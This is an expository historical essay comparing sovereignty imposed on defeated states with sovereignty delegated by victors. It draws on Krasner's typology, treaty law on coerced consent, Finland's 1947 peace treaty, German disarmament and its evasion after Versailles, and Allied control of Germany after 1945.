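# Sovereignty Imposed on Defeated States and Sovereignty Delegated by Victors

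## What it means to impose control on a state or to delegate it

Since the First World War, the winners of major wars have put several of the losers under foreign inspection, occupation or economic control. The winners also founded international institutions, in which they kept far more of their own freedom. On 29 April 1946 the Allied Control Council (1946), through which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France governed occupied Germany, issued a law on German science. The list of banned applied research that the Allied Control Council (1947) printed with the law begins with nuclear physics. Within months the Americans and the Soviets disagreed over whether international inspectors should have access to their own atomic plants. Germany had no central government to agree to the ban, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union could each refuse inspection.

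Sovereignty here means a state's legal right and practical ability to govern its territory without taking orders from outside. Delegation is a state's own decision to let an international body decide or act on its behalf, as the members of the European Union (EU) did when they set up the European Court of Justice. Pooling is deciding jointly by vote, so that the others can outvote a member and still bind it, as in the EU's qualified majority voting. Imposed control means limits or inspection that a state accepts because it has lost a war or is under occupation and cannot refuse. An EU government on the losing side of a vote and the Germans of 1946 both had to live with rules they disliked, but they differed in how those rules came about and in what they could do about them afterwards.

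### What a state can lose

A state can lose some kinds of sovereignty while keeping others. *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) distinguishes four kinds. Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border. Domestic sovereignty is the government's authority at home and its power to enforce that authority. Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the absence of outside authority within the state. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, and with it the capacity to sign treaties.

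A state can have one kind of sovereignty without another. Somalia in the late 1990s could not police its borders, but it could keep its Vattelian sovereignty as long as no outsider tried to run its institutions. Communist Poland lacked Vattelian sovereignty, even though other states recognised it and signed agreements with it. For a time, its minister of defence was a marshal in the Soviet army.

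The distinction between legal and Vattelian sovereignty explains how delegation can both exercise sovereignty and reduce it. A government uses its legal sovereignty, the right to make treaties, to give away part of its Vattelian sovereignty. Imposed control removes Vattelian sovereignty without the government's free agreement, but may leave legal sovereignty intact, so that the state continues to sign treaties under supervision.

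Krasner also argues that there was never a time when states were fully their own masters. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648, usually treated as the origin of the sovereign state, had almost nothing to do with the principle of non-intervention. Vattel and Christian Wolff worked out that principle more than a century later, and the United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s. On his account, every major peace treaty since 1648 breached the model in some way. He concedes that many of his examples prove little about frequency, since he picked them because sovereignty had been compromised, and he turns to the big peace settlements partly as a check. Even so, the inspection of a defeated state looks like an extreme case of something common.

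### Krasner's four ways of compromising sovereignty

Krasner sorts these breaches into four types, according to whether the arrangement leaves anybody worse off than before and whether one side's behaviour depends on what the other side does.

| Type | Is anyone worse off? | Does each side's conduct depend on the other's? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | No | No | European governments sign a human rights convention whose court can issue rulings that bind them |
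| Contract | No | Yes | The Ottoman Empire, close to default in 1881, hands its creditors control of some of its revenues |
| Coercion | Yes | Yes | At Berlin in 1878 the great powers make religious equality a condition of recognising Serbia |
| Imposition | Yes | No | After the First World War the victors require minority protections of the new Polish state |

Governments enter the first two willingly because they prefer the arrangement to going without it. In the other two, a stronger state removes the option of keeping the old situation. Economic sanctions are a typical case of coercion. The target can endure the sanctions or change its policy, but it cannot return to its situation before them.

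The last two rows of the table describe similar demands. Serbia in 1878 and Poland after 1918 both had to promise equal treatment regardless of religion in order to be recognized. Krasner calls the first case coercion because Balkan leaders had some leverage and could hope to evade the clauses later. He calls the second imposition because Poland's would-be rulers would have had no state if they refused. He writes that coercion and imposition lie on a continuum, depending on how much the weaker side would lose by refusing. That seems right, but the classification then depends on what would have happened after a refusal, which nobody observed. A reader who doubts that the victors would have left Poland without a state will classify the same treaty as coercion.

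Krasner adds that imposition has happened only where the major powers agreed or respected each other's spheres of influence. This matters for defeated states because, when those powers disagree, even a weak target can find a patron and resist.

### What the law makes of forced consent

Lawyers ask a narrower question, whether a treaty is valid if a state had no choice but to sign it. According to the commentary in the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) by the International Law Commission, the body of jurists that drafts treaty law for the UN, the traditional doctrine before the League of Nations was that a threat or use of force did not affect a treaty's validity. War was a lawful way of settling disputes, so what a state gained by it was lawful too. The League's Covenant, the Pact of Paris of 1928, the trials of Axis war criminals and finally the United Nations Charter gradually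 undid that doctrine. The Commission concluded that the opposite rule was already law.

That rule became Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In the official British text, published by the UK foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980), the article voids any treaty obtained by the threat or use of force in breach of the legal principles in the UN Charter. The whole treaty is void, because Article 44 does not allow its harmless clauses to be kept. The coerced state can still challenge the treaty after complying with it for years, whereas under Article 45 it could lose that right if the defect were error or fraud. Under Article 69, the coerced state may also demand that the earlier position be restored as far as possible, but the state that coerced it may not.

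The Commission made such a treaty void outright, not merely open to challenge, so that a state that had escaped the threat could decide as a legal equal whether to keep the terms. If it kept them, it would in effect be making a new treaty.

Some jurists objected that the rule would be useless, because the threat that made a state sign would also make it comply, whatever the law said. The Commission answered that the United Nations provided a framework in which the rule could work. But the objection keeps much of its force when the coercing state has a veto in the Security Council.

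Some members of the Commission wanted Article 52 to cover pressure other than force, such as a threat to strangle a country's economy. The majority limited the wording to force and left the exact scope of that term to later interpretation of the Charter. Article 52 is also not retroactive, so a peace treaty that victors extracted before the modern law on force existed, such as Versailles, remains valid.

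Under Article 75, nothing in the Convention prejudices obligations that arise for an aggressor state from measures that other states take against it in conformity with the Charter. In practice this works as an exception to Article 52, and people often call it one, but the legal structure is a little different. The Commission reasoned that terms imposed on an aggressor would not infringe Article 52, because that article covers only unlawful force. Bothe (1967), in *Comments on Arts. 49 and 70 of the ILC's 1966 Draft Articles*, made a similar distinction, calling Article 52 (then draft Article 49) a positive rule and Article 75 (then draft Article 70) only a statement of what the draft leaves unregulated.

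The reservation matters more elsewhere in the Convention. A treaty ordinarily creates no obligation for a state that is not a party unless that state accepts the obligation in writing, but an aggressor may not have this protection. Some members of the Commission worried that governments would brand a rival an aggressor just to escape inconvenient treaties, so the article covers only measures that conform to the Charter.

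The legal test is whether the force was lawful, not how much choice the signer had. A treaty can stand even if lawful force left the defeated state no choice but to sign. A state under ruinous economic pressure may also be bound by what it signs, depending on how one reads the Charter.

### Four questions, and Finland in 1947

Four questions help in comparing arrangements across a century. Could the state refuse? Whom do the rules bind? Who votes on them? Who can end them? The first question concerns the signing, and the others concern what follows.

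The first case is Finland, which fought the Soviet Union alongside Germany until an armistice in 1944 and signed a peace treaty in Paris in February 1947. Pauli Järvenpää describes this history in a chapter of Fred Tanner's *From Versailles to Baghdad* (1992), a United Nations study of arms limits on defeated states.

Finland had no practical way to refuse the treaty's military limits. The Allies negotiated the text among themselves, and Finland had no vote. Its delegation asked for a navy of 20,000 tons instead of 10,000 and an air force of 200 aircraft instead of 60, but neither request had any effect. The treaty limited Finland's army to 34,400 men and banned it from having submarines, guided missiles or atomic weapons, while the other parties accepted no such limits. Finland also could not end the restrictions by itself. Under Article 22, they stayed in force until Finland and the Allied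 powers agreed to change them or, once Finland had joined the United Nations, until Finland and the Security Council did. The last restrictions remained until 1990.

The treaty's terms were almost entirely one-sided, but the Finns had more room than the text suggests. Britain and the Soviet Union disagreed about what the treaty meant. It capped the three services at 41,900 personnel. The British read this as a limit on everyone in the country with military training, which would have ruled out a reserve, while the Soviets were more permissive. The Finns counted only professional soldiers and the conscripts then in training, and over the decades they built a trained reserve of more than a million men. They also applied the limit of 60 aircraft only to combat aircraft. In January 1951 the British air attaché in Helsinki counted 123 aircraft of all kinds, but Britain chose not to complain officially.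 This fits Krasner's point that imposition requires agreement among strong states.

Tanner holds that controls of this kind are unilateral and coercive, and that coercion prevents them from becoming lasting agreements. Finland's case partly supports this view. The clauses formally remained in force for more than four decades, but the Finns spent much of that time reinterpreting them.

The European human rights system is quite different, because governments chose to join it and its obligations fall on all of them. Investigators found that Greece's military regime had violated human rights. Facing expulsion from the Council of Europe, the regime withdrew, which Finland could not do.

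### Where the categories run together

The first of the four questions is the hardest to answer with a yes or a no. Finland's parliament approved the peace treaty unanimously, and Järvenpää reports widespread relief in the country because the treaty ended the Allied control commission in Helsinki. The vote was real in that the deputies preferred the treaty to the alternative, but the Allies had decided what that alternative was.

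A state can be in this position without having lost a war. If stronger states can go ahead with an arrangement on their own, and doing so leaves outsiders worse off than before, another state can't keep its old situation by staying out, and signing becomes the better of two poor options. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls this go-it-alone power. Krasner discusses it both as a qualification to his account of voluntary contracts and as a means of coercion, which shows how close the two are. Where no one threatens force, Article 52 gives no clear ground for calling such a signature void.

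Greece in 1897 was a mixed case. It had lost a war with Turkey over Crete and could pay neither its foreign debt nor the indemnity that Turkey demanded. Germany, France and private creditors pressed for an international commission of control, and Greece accepted once it was clear that it could not get new loans otherwise. Each major power appointed one member. The commission had absolute control over the revenues it chose to service the debt and the indemnity, including the state monopolies on salt, matches and playing cards and the customs of Piraeus. Krasner discusses the arrangement under contracts, presumably because Greece preferred a loan with the commission to no loan at all. A member of the Greek parliament argued that the commission suspended Greece's independence.

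## Germany's disarmament after 1919 and what the victors accepted for themselves

Greece in 1897 wanted the loan that came with foreign control, but Germany in 1919 wanted none of the controls in the Treaty of Versailles and received only peace and a promise that other countries would also reduce their armaments. The promise went back to the armistice. In October 1918 Germany asked the American president, Woodrow Wilson, for an end to the war, and the two governments settled on his Fourteen Points as the basis for peace. Point Four called for guarantees, "given and taken", that nations would cut their armaments to the lowest level consistent with domestic safety. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US government's arms control agency, conclude that Germany had accepted a duty to disarm only as part of a mutual obligation.

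The peace conference kept Germany out of the drafting. After seeing the text, the German delegates offered to accept the military terms if Germany could join the League of Nations at once, the League's other members cut their armaments and abolished conscription within two years, and there was no international supervision. The Allies rejected these conditions but promised to immediately open negotiations on a general reduction of armaments. They added that success would depend largely on how well Germany carried out its own part. The German parliament then approved the treaty under the threat of invasion and a continued blockade, according to *The Versailles Treaty* (1919), from German History in Documents and Images.

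### What Part V required

Part V of the treaty, Articles 159 to 213, contained the military terms. By 31 March 1920 Germany had to reduce its army to 100,000 men, including no more than 4,000 officers, and could use it only to keep order at home and guard the frontiers. The army could have at most seven infantry and three cavalry divisions. This cap made it harder to build a cadre army, in which a few professionals keep a large number of skeleton units ready for recruits to fill. Germany also had to dissolve its General Staff, the body that planned its wars, and give up conscription. Its police could grow only in proportion to the increase in population since 1913.

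The limit of 100,000 men on the German army came out of a bargain between Britain and France. According to Tanner, the British wanted Germany to have a volunteer army, and the French, who relied on conscripts, feared the precedent. France gave way in return for a smaller German army. The proposed limit fell from 400,000 men to 200,000, then to 140,000 and finally to 100,000.

The treaty also limited how many rifles, guns and shells these ten divisions could hold, and Germany had to hand over any excess for destruction. It could make new weapons only in factories the Allies had approved, which forced many arms works to close or switch to civilian goods. The treaty banned Germany from importing or exporting arms and from having tanks, poison gas, submarines or military aircraft. The navy kept 15,000 men, six battleships and thirty smaller warships. Germany also had to demolish its fortifications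 west of the Rhine and within fifty kilometres east of it.

The Allies set up three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control to check Germany's disarmament, one each for the land, naval and air terms. Article 205 allowed them to go anywhere in Germany as often as they thought desirable, and the German authorities had no right to refuse. The Germans had to carry out the destruction themselves while the commissions watched, whereas UN inspectors took charge of it in Iraq after 1991. Germany paid for the destruction and, under Article 207, for the commissions. The notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, part of an annotated text of the treaty, list charges totaling about 29 million gold marks. Tanner gives a higher figure, more than 38 million by 1924, without explaining what it includes.

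The victors found it harder to agree on how long inspection would last. The French prime minister refused to sign if the disarmament terms had an expiry date, while the American delegates knew that their Senate would never agree to keep officers in Germany indefinitely. The compromise set no end date for the limits, but the commissions could supervise only those clauses that carried a deadline. Burns and Urquidi count 23 deadlines, covering about half of the terms. After the commissions left, Article 213 obliged Germany to assist any investigation that the Council of the League thought necessary, and the Council could order one by majority vote.

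Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies, also proposed controls on Germany's military budget, but the treaty left them out. Germany later spent heavily on military research and on a new kind of battleship that combined speed and large guns within the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons.

### How the inspectors worked

The land commission, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission (IMCC), was based in Berlin under the presidency of a French general, Charles Nollet, and had subcommissions for manpower, armaments and fortifications. Tanner puts its strength at about 400 Allied officers and another thousand support staff, and counts 33,381 control visits. The visits took place over thirty-nine and a half months, an average of more than 800 a month, so inspections were under way for less than half of the time between 1919 and 1927.

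France had four of the IMCC's nine votes, Britain had two, and Italy, Japan and Belgium had one each. Belgium tended to side with France, and together they had a majority. France held this position partly because French officers took the places intended for Americans after the US Senate rejected the treaty. In 1923 the Conference of Ambassadors, the committee of Allied diplomats in Paris that oversaw the IMCC, replaced majority voting with unanimity, which allowed Britain to block any French proposal.

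The commissions had wide access but very little power. Burns and Urquidi point out that their role was much closer to the French *contrôle*, which means inspection and auditing, than to the English "control", which suggests command. When inspectors found a violation, they could only report it upwards to Foch's military committee at Versailles, then to the ambassadors, and finally to the Allied heads of government.

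Allied inspectors started late because the Treaty of Versailles did not come into force until 10 January 1920, more than six months after Germany signed it, mainly because nobody knew what the United States would do. Meanwhile, the German army demobilised unsupervised, hundreds of thousands of weapons ended up with civilians, and paramilitary groups could legally recruit and arm. The Allies therefore never had a reliable starting inventory, and they argued with Germany for years about how much it had already destroyed.

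The treaty also did not define "war material", so IMCC officers had to decide case by case. General J. H. Morgan, a British member of the commission, wondered whether a field kitchen counted, or an ingot of gun steel that had not yet been bored. Nitrogen compounds were used in both fertiliser and gunpowder, and the machines that made sporting rifles were practically the same as those that made military ones.

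Inspectors also met obstruction, most of it petty. The German liaison officers who had to accompany them would fail to appear, and a barracks commander could then refuse entry because nobody had come to vouch for the visitors. In the autumn of 1922 crowds in Ingolstadt and Passau stoned Allied vehicles. General Francis Bingham, who ran the armaments subcommission, nonetheless reported that apart from such incidents the work had gone smoothly. To make up for the lack of cooperation, the Allies used money advanced by the German government to pay informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of any hidden weapons they led inspectors to, with a limit of 10,000 marks. Tanner repeats the IMCC's claim to have received 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe, since that is roughly one for every three people in the country.

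### From the first delays to the withdrawal of 1927

The Allies agreed that Germany was behind schedule but disagreed about why. At San Remo in April 1920 the Italian prime minister, Francesco Nitti, said that they could either accuse the German government of bad faith or accept that it faced real difficulties, which he thought more likely. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, agreed with him. Alexandre Millerand of France did not believe in German good faith at all. Each side's view of German motives determined whether it favored giving Germany more time or imposing sanctions.

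The inspectors couldn't settle whether Germany was deliberately delaying its disarmament. In reports that summer, Bingham found no definite violation apart from some guns made at Essen, and blamed the delays on Germany's internal chaos. The fortifications subcommission described passive obstruction that gave way slowly under pressure. When Foch's committee drafted a protocol accusing Germany of "bad faith", Lloyd George had the phrase changed to "lack of goodwill".

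The Allies made their sharpest joint threat a year later, in the London ultimatum of 5 May 1921. Germany was also behind on reparations, and the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, the centre of German heavy industry, unless Germany accepted their demands at once. Germany accepted. By August Foch's committee could report that Germany had destroyed the weapons the Allies had listed, abolished conscription, closed or converted its military schools and handed over information on explosives. The army was down to 100,000 men, but the committee had already reported that figure in December 1920, so the ultimatum did not cause the reduction. In May 1922 the *New York Times* reported that some 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft had been destroyed.

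The Allies dissolved the air commission that spring and replaced it with a smaller committee. In September 1922 they offered to do the same for the land and naval commissions if Germany settled five remaining points, including the organisation of its police and the conversion of certain factories. Germany replied that if it had carried out most of the terms, the League should now take over, as the treaty provided.

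While they were still arguing, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over unpaid reparations, not weapons. Britain dissociated itself from the occupation. Germany responded with passive resistance and refused any inspection that included French or Belgian officers. The inspectors made three visits that year. Tanner links the IMCC's slower pace after 1923 to the new unanimity rule, but the occupation had already nearly stopped inspections, so it's hard to tell how much difference the British veto made on its own.

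Inspection resumed only after another ultimatum, in May 1924, and after French elections had brought in a more conciliatory government under Édouard Herriot. Germany agreed to a single general inspection, which ran from 8 September 1924 to late January 1925 and involved more than 2,000 visits.

Tanner writes that this inspection found Germany in compliance "in 95 percent of the cases". He takes the figure from a 1990 working paper by M. Efinger, published at Tübingen, and gives no method, so it could refer to treaty clauses, sites visited or weapons. The Allies themselves named six faults in January 1925, including a General Staff under another name and the short-term training of recruits. In June they listed thirteen, with several dozen specific charges. They considered these serious enough to stay in the Rhineland, the German territory along the Rhine that their troops had held since the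 armistice. The treaty required them to leave its northern zone, around Cologne, on 10 January 1925 if Germany had met its obligations.

In the Locarno treaties of 1925, Germany accepted its western borders, and Britain and Italy guaranteed them. That November the Allies agreed to evacuate the northern zone even though three points on the list were still open, among them the General Staff and the secret military associations. Morgan later described the IMCC's withdrawal as a concession the Allies made to get Locarno, and the order of events supports him.

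Tanner's chapter has the last Allied troops leaving the Rhineland by January 1926, but they had left only the northern zone. Germany and four Allied governments signed the agreement to evacuate the rest on 30 August 1929 (UK Parliament, *International Agreement for the Evacuation of the Rhineland Territory*, 1929). The British foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, told the Commons that he expected the French troops to be gone by 30 June 1930 (Hansard, 1930), and the chronology in Weimarer Republik's *June 1930* confirms that the Allies finished on that day. Allied soldiers thus stayed on German soil for more than three years after the last inspectors had gone, which gave the Allies a continuing hold over Germany.

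The IMCC stopped work on 31 January 1927. Germany had joined the League the previous September, and in December the Allies had agreed to withdraw the commission, although a dispute over new fortifications on Germany's eastern border was still unsettled. The Allies wanted Germany to demolish 88 of them, and Germany offered to demolish 20. The day after the commission closed, the two sides settled on 28, and individual Allied experts went to check the demolition. Legal responsibility for supervising Germany then passed to the League under Article 213. Burns and Urquidi found that the League never carried out an inspection in Germany and was never asked to.

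### Evasion as policy

While the diplomats argued about delays, the German army was deliberately evading the treaty. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded it from 1920 to 1926, spread the work of the General Staff over several offices and trained his small army as the core of a much larger one. In a memorandum of September 1922, he wrote that he wanted the civilian government to know nothing about his dealings with the Soviet Union. But Burns and Urquidi cite research that found that leading ministers in every cabinet of the 1920s had at least a general idea of the army's secret activities, and that some actively helped.

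Cooperation with the Soviets gave Germany places to work that Allied inspectors could not visit. After talks in 1921, the German army signed a preliminary contract in March 1922 with the aircraft company Junkers, which was to build planes on Soviet territory. The German and Soviet armies later cooperated on tanks, poison gas and pilot training. Germany could test banned weapons, and the Soviet Union, also an outcast among the powers, gained technology and military know-how. Private firms did similar work in neutral countries. For example, the German navy subsidised a design office in The Hague that preserved Germany's knowledge of submarines. Burns and Urquidi doubt that such work abroad broke the treaty.

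In December 1926 German Social Democrats leaked the Soviet connection to the *Manchester Guardian*, and Moscow confirmed it. The Allies took no action and went ahead with withdrawing the IMCC a few weeks later. Tanner thinks the Allies were by then more worried about a German–Soviet alliance than about the violations.

Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that the inspectors missed no significant evasion. That is hard to reconcile with their own account of the Soviet projects, which they say the Allies knew nothing about in the early years. They also admit that people who break treaties may not put their violations in writing.

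But the evasion had produced little by the early 1930s. In 1931 the army had ten working tanks and about seventy aircraft, and in March 1933 it reported that it had ammunition for two weeks of war with Poland. The historian Berenice Carroll examined the army's mobilisation plans and found no significant increase in rearmament after the inspectors left. Her reasons include German domestic law, fear of League sanctions and many Germans' opposition to rearming, and Burns and Urquidi add the cost. So the military limits largely held for more than a decade, including six years without any commission. They collapsed after Adolf Hitler came to power in 1933. In March 1935 he announced an air force, conscription and an army of 36 divisions, and a year later he sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland.

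### Rules the victors made for themselves

In February 1919, during a disarmament discussion in the commission drafting the League's founding charter, the Covenant, the French delegate Léon Bourgeois proposed international inspection of all members' forces, as well as a standing organisation for a League army. Wilson answered that the US Constitution forbade it and that "no nation will consent to control". Burns and Urquidi call his legal argument somewhat specious.

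Bourgeois explained that by control he meant only a means of verifying what each country produced. Wilson replied that nobody could prepare a serious war in secret, and that the League's members would have to trust one another's good faith. Lord Robert Cecil, for Britain, objected that a League that could enforce upper limits might also enforce minimum ones, and that the British people would not let outsiders tell them how many soldiers to keep. On 13 February the commission rejected the French amendment on inspection by twelve votes to three. Bourgeois brought it back in March, and Wilson said that such powers would suit a union of states with a common legislature. Bourgeois raised it again in April, but the French government did not insist.

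Wilson wanted the League to look into abolishing conscription everywhere. The French and Italian delegates objected even to an inquiry, and Bourgeois called conscription a fundamental issue of democracy. Wilson removed the passage from the draft Covenant. The Treaty of Versailles, which contained the Covenant as Part I, abolished conscription for Germany in Part V.

Article 8 of the Covenant governed the members' own armaments. The League's Council would draw up plans for reducing them, and each government would decide whether to adopt those plans. Once a government had adopted a limit, it needed the Council's agreement to exceed it. The British Admiralty had wanted governments to be able to exceed a limit simply by giving notice, but Wilson refused, so Article 8 would bind any state that accepted a limit. No state ever did, because the members never agreed on a plan. Article 5 required unanimity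 for decisions of the Council and the Assembly unless the Covenant or the treaty provided otherwise, and Article 213 of the treaty, on investigations in Germany, was one such exception.

The United States accepted even less. In March 1920 the Treaty of Versailles fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds majority in the Senate, and the country stayed out of the League. The separate peace of 1921, printed as the U.S. Congress' *Treaty of Peace with Germany*, nevertheless reserved for the Americans the rights that Part V would have given them over Germany, and freed them from any obligation under the League's Covenant. Because of the Senate's refusal, a joint American and British guarantee of France against German attack also lapsed, which helps explain why French governments were so determined to keep the inspectors.

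The victors did limit their own weapons in one field. In the Washington naval treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep their battleship fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3, with France and Italy at about 1.75 each. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of American strength and settled for 60, and in exchange the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. There were no inspectors, so each navy relied on published figures, naval attachés and its own intelligence. This probably worked tolerably well because the ships took years to build in known yards.

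The four questions from the previous section give very different answers for the two sides.

| Question | Germany under Part V | League members under the Covenant | Naval powers at Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the state refuse? | Only by facing invasion and blockade | Yes, and the United States did | Yes |
| Whom did the rules bind? | Germany, with similar terms for its allies in other treaties | Every member, but only to limits it had adopted | All five powers, in unequal amounts |
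| Who voted? | The Allies on the IMCC, and later the League Council by majority | All the states represented, by unanimity | All five powers, when they negotiated the treaty |
| Who could end them? | The Allies, or the League Council once they had handed over | A member could leave on two years' notice | Any of the five, on two years' notice, from the end of 1936 |

In September 1926 Germany took a permanent seat on the League Council, which gave it a vote in the body that could order an investigation of its own disarmament. Germany had no veto, because the Council could decide by majority.

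The Allies had promised to negotiate general disarmament immediately, but the conference did not open until February 1932, in Geneva. Germany demanded equality, meaning that either the others would disarm towards its level or it could rearm towards theirs. It walked out that summer and returned in December, after Britain, France, Italy and the United States had accepted the principle of equal rights within a system that gave security to all. In October 1933 the Western powers proposed several years of supervision before Germany could have the weapons that the others kept. On 14 October Hitler withdrew Germany from the conference and announced that it was leaving the League.

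### Why the controls failed

One explanation is humiliation. Tanner argues that foreign officers in uniform, free to go anywhere, caused resentment among Germans that in the long run harmed the Allies more than disarmament helped them. In 1933 General Wilhelm Groener went further, arguing that the treaty had driven young men into extremist paramilitary groups, including the Nazis, by abolishing conscription. Germans certainly hated the IMCC. It closed factories when work was already scarce, and in the east the army was expected to hold a disputed border with Poland with very few men.

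But the timing does not fit this explanation well. Many of the paramilitary groups formed in 1919, before the inspectors had any authority and while the old army was still breaking up. The Nazis won only 12 seats in parliament in 1928, the year after the inspectors left, and 107 in September 1930, less than three months after the last foreign troops had gone. The Depression had begun by then and probably mattered more. Humiliation may have made the treaty easier for Hitler to attack without bringing him to power. Groener also had a reason to blame the treaty, because he was a general who had been minister of defence under it.

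There is better evidence that divisions among the enforcers weakened disarmament. Germany moved quickly to disarm after the Allies made a joint threat in 1921, but France and Belgium lost the inspections altogether when they acted without Britain in 1923. From 1928 Foch's committee repeatedly complained to the Conference of Ambassadors, about unarmed officers at a ski championship in the demilitarised zone and about seaplanes at naval manoeuvres, but the British representative kept refusing to sign a protest because he thought the League was now responsible. Historians still accept this account. According to *The Treaty of Versailles, German Disarmament and the International Order* (2023), British and French differences about the purpose of disarmament shaped the IMCC's work and hindered the shared understandings that a stable order needed. This also fits Krasner's view that strong states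 can impose terms only while they agree among themselves.

Even Allied unity would have had its limits. In early 1932 the British military attaché in Berlin, Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, asked whether the Allies could go on suppressing Germany's potential by methods that ultimately rested on superior strength. He thought that petty restrictions led to petty evasions, and gave the example of dummy anti-tank guns that were complete except for their wooden barrels and that regiments could have turned into real weapons within hours. An Allied government that agreed with him had little reason to threaten war over such evasions.

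Tanner blames the failure less on the one-sided terms than on the League's inability to move on to general disarmament. The promise of general disarmament appeared in Point Four, in the Allied reply of 1919 and in the preamble to Part V, which gives a general limitation of armaments by all nations as the reason Germany was disarming. Burns and Urquidi doubt that breaking this promise legally released Germany, but they think it gave Germany a strong moral argument, which prepared people in Britain and America to accept the end of the military terms.

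The promise of general disarmament explains less about German behaviour. The army began evading the treaty in 1920, long before anyone could say that the promise had failed, and a conference would hardly have made Seeckt stop. Hitler left the disarmament conference ten months after the Western powers had conceded equality in principle. But that concession came more than twelve years late and with conditions, and a German government might have accepted it in the 1920s, though this is a guess because no one offered it then.

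The Allies' promise on disarmament helps explain why they split over enforcement. A British minister who thought the Allies had broken that promise was less willing to send troops when Germany broke the treaty. On 18 June 1935, three months after Hitler had renounced the air and army limits, Britain signed an agreement with Germany without first consulting France. It allowed Germany a fleet of 35 per cent of British tonnage and in effect cancelled the naval clauses of Versailles. Hitler had proposed this limit himself, and he renounced it too in April 1939.

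## The occupations of Germany and Japan after 1945

After 1919 Allied officers inspected German barracks while a German government continued to run the country. In 1945 the Allies occupied all of Germany and governed it themselves. Tanner points out that victors who govern a defeated state do not need a separate system for controlling its weapons, because it has no army or war ministry left to monitor. They can order a laboratory or an arms factory to close.

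### Germany without a government

On 5 June 1945, four weeks after the German surrender, the American, Soviet, British and French commanders signed a declaration in Berlin by which their governments assumed "supreme authority" over Germany, including the powers of its high command and its national, state and local governments (US State Department, *Allied Declaration Regarding the Defeat of Germany*, 1945). The four governments noted that Germany had no central authority that could keep order or carry out the victors' demands. They said they were not annexing the country, but claimed the right to fix its borders and impose whatever further requirements they thought necessary.

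Germany in 1945 is the extreme case of imposed control, since no German government was left to accept or refuse anything. Only the Allies had to sign the 1945 declaration, whereas the Treaty of Versailles had needed a German signature.

The Allied Control Council (1945) approved a longer list of requirements on 20 September, and the US State Department later published the text. Germans could not make commitments to foreign countries, leave Germany without a permit or own any aircraft. The Allies could direct the whole economy, from farming to finance, and Germans had to hand over any research related to war, including research by private firms. Germany no longer had the foreign ministry and small army it had kept after 1919.

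The four governments' *Statement on Control Machinery in Germany* (1945) set out how they would run the country. Each commander held supreme authority in his own zone, and the four together formed the Allied Control Council, which decided matters affecting Germany as a whole and had to be unanimous. The Council announced the arrangement to the Germans on 30 August in its *Proclamation N° 1 from the Control Council for Germany* (1945).

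After Britain gained the power to block the inspectors' decisions in 1923, a blocked proposal was dropped. The Control Council required unanimity, but a commander who blocked a common rule could still make his own rule for his zone. The Council therefore worked only while the four powers wanted similar things, and it stopped meeting when the Soviet representative walked out in March 1948.

### The limits on German industry

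In March 1946 the four powers agreed on a plan for the German economy (Office of Military Government for Germany, 1946). Germany could keep enough steelworks to make 7.5 million tons of ingots a year, but could not make more than 5.8 million in any year without the Control Council's approval. It was to keep its older steelworks as far as practicable, which left the newer ones available as reparations. Industry, apart from building, would shrink to about 50 or 55 per cent of its 1938 level.

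The plan banned some industries completely, including aircraft, sea-going ships, magnesium and radioactive materials. The planners compromised on several others that had both military and civilian uses. Germany could go on making synthetic petrol, synthetic rubber and ball bearings until it could obtain and pay for imports. The planners even expected Germany to make a specific number of shoes, 1.7 pairs per head, and they allowed 10,000 motorcycles a year with engines between 60 and 250 cubic centimetres and none with larger engines.

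The Allies wanted the plan to remove Germany's capacity for war, provide reparations in the form of factories, and leave Germany able to support itself without outside help. These aims were hard to combine because the third depended on exports from an economy that was supposed to lose half of its industry. The planners also assumed that the four zones would form a single economic unit, which never happened.

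The occupiers did not fully trust one another, so inspections now also served to check on the other powers. In the spring of 1946 the Council agreed to set up commissions of all four powers to visit factories in every zone and check how much capacity remained. The power occupying the zone supplied each commission's chairman, who settled disagreements, subject to review in Berlin. A Soviet official could inspect a factory in the Ruhr, for example, but a British chairman ruled first on any disagreement about the findings.

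The steel limit soon rose. In August 1947 the Americans and the British, who had merged their zones economically, allowed those two zones alone 10.7 million tons a year. By the end of 1949 the ceiling for the three western zones was a little over 11 million tons, almost twice what the four powers had allowed for the whole of Germany. In the first years, shortages of coal and transport probably held down production more than the limits did.

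### Law No. 25 and German science

The Treaty of Versailles had left Germany free to spend heavily on military research. The Allies closed that gap in April 1946 with the Allied Control Council's Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*.

The law treated fundamental and applied research differently. Fundamental research meant exploratory work to discover new knowledge, laws of nature or materials. Applied research meant applying knowledge in industry, improving a known manufacturing process or testing prototypes. The law classified both by how closely they related to weapons.

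It banned applied research on anything wholly or primarily military, and on named subjects including nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rockets and jet engines, shipbuilding, radar, remote control, and electronic methods of coding messages. A separate schedule from the Allied Control Council covered chemicals, including high explosives and rocket fuels, but exempted some poison gases with ordinary industrial uses, such as chlorine and phosgene.

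A second group of subjects needed written permission from the zone commander. It included radio and television broadcasting, electronic valves, ball bearings, synthetic oil, synthetic rubber, industrial explosives, and applied work on radioactivity for anything other than medicine.

Fundamental research remained legal unless it was military in nature or needed installations that, because of their size or special construction, would also be valuable for military work. A physicist could therefore still study the atomic nucleus, but not with a large machine that could also serve a weapons programme. Before starting, the research establishment had to notify the zone commander and describe what the work might lead to.

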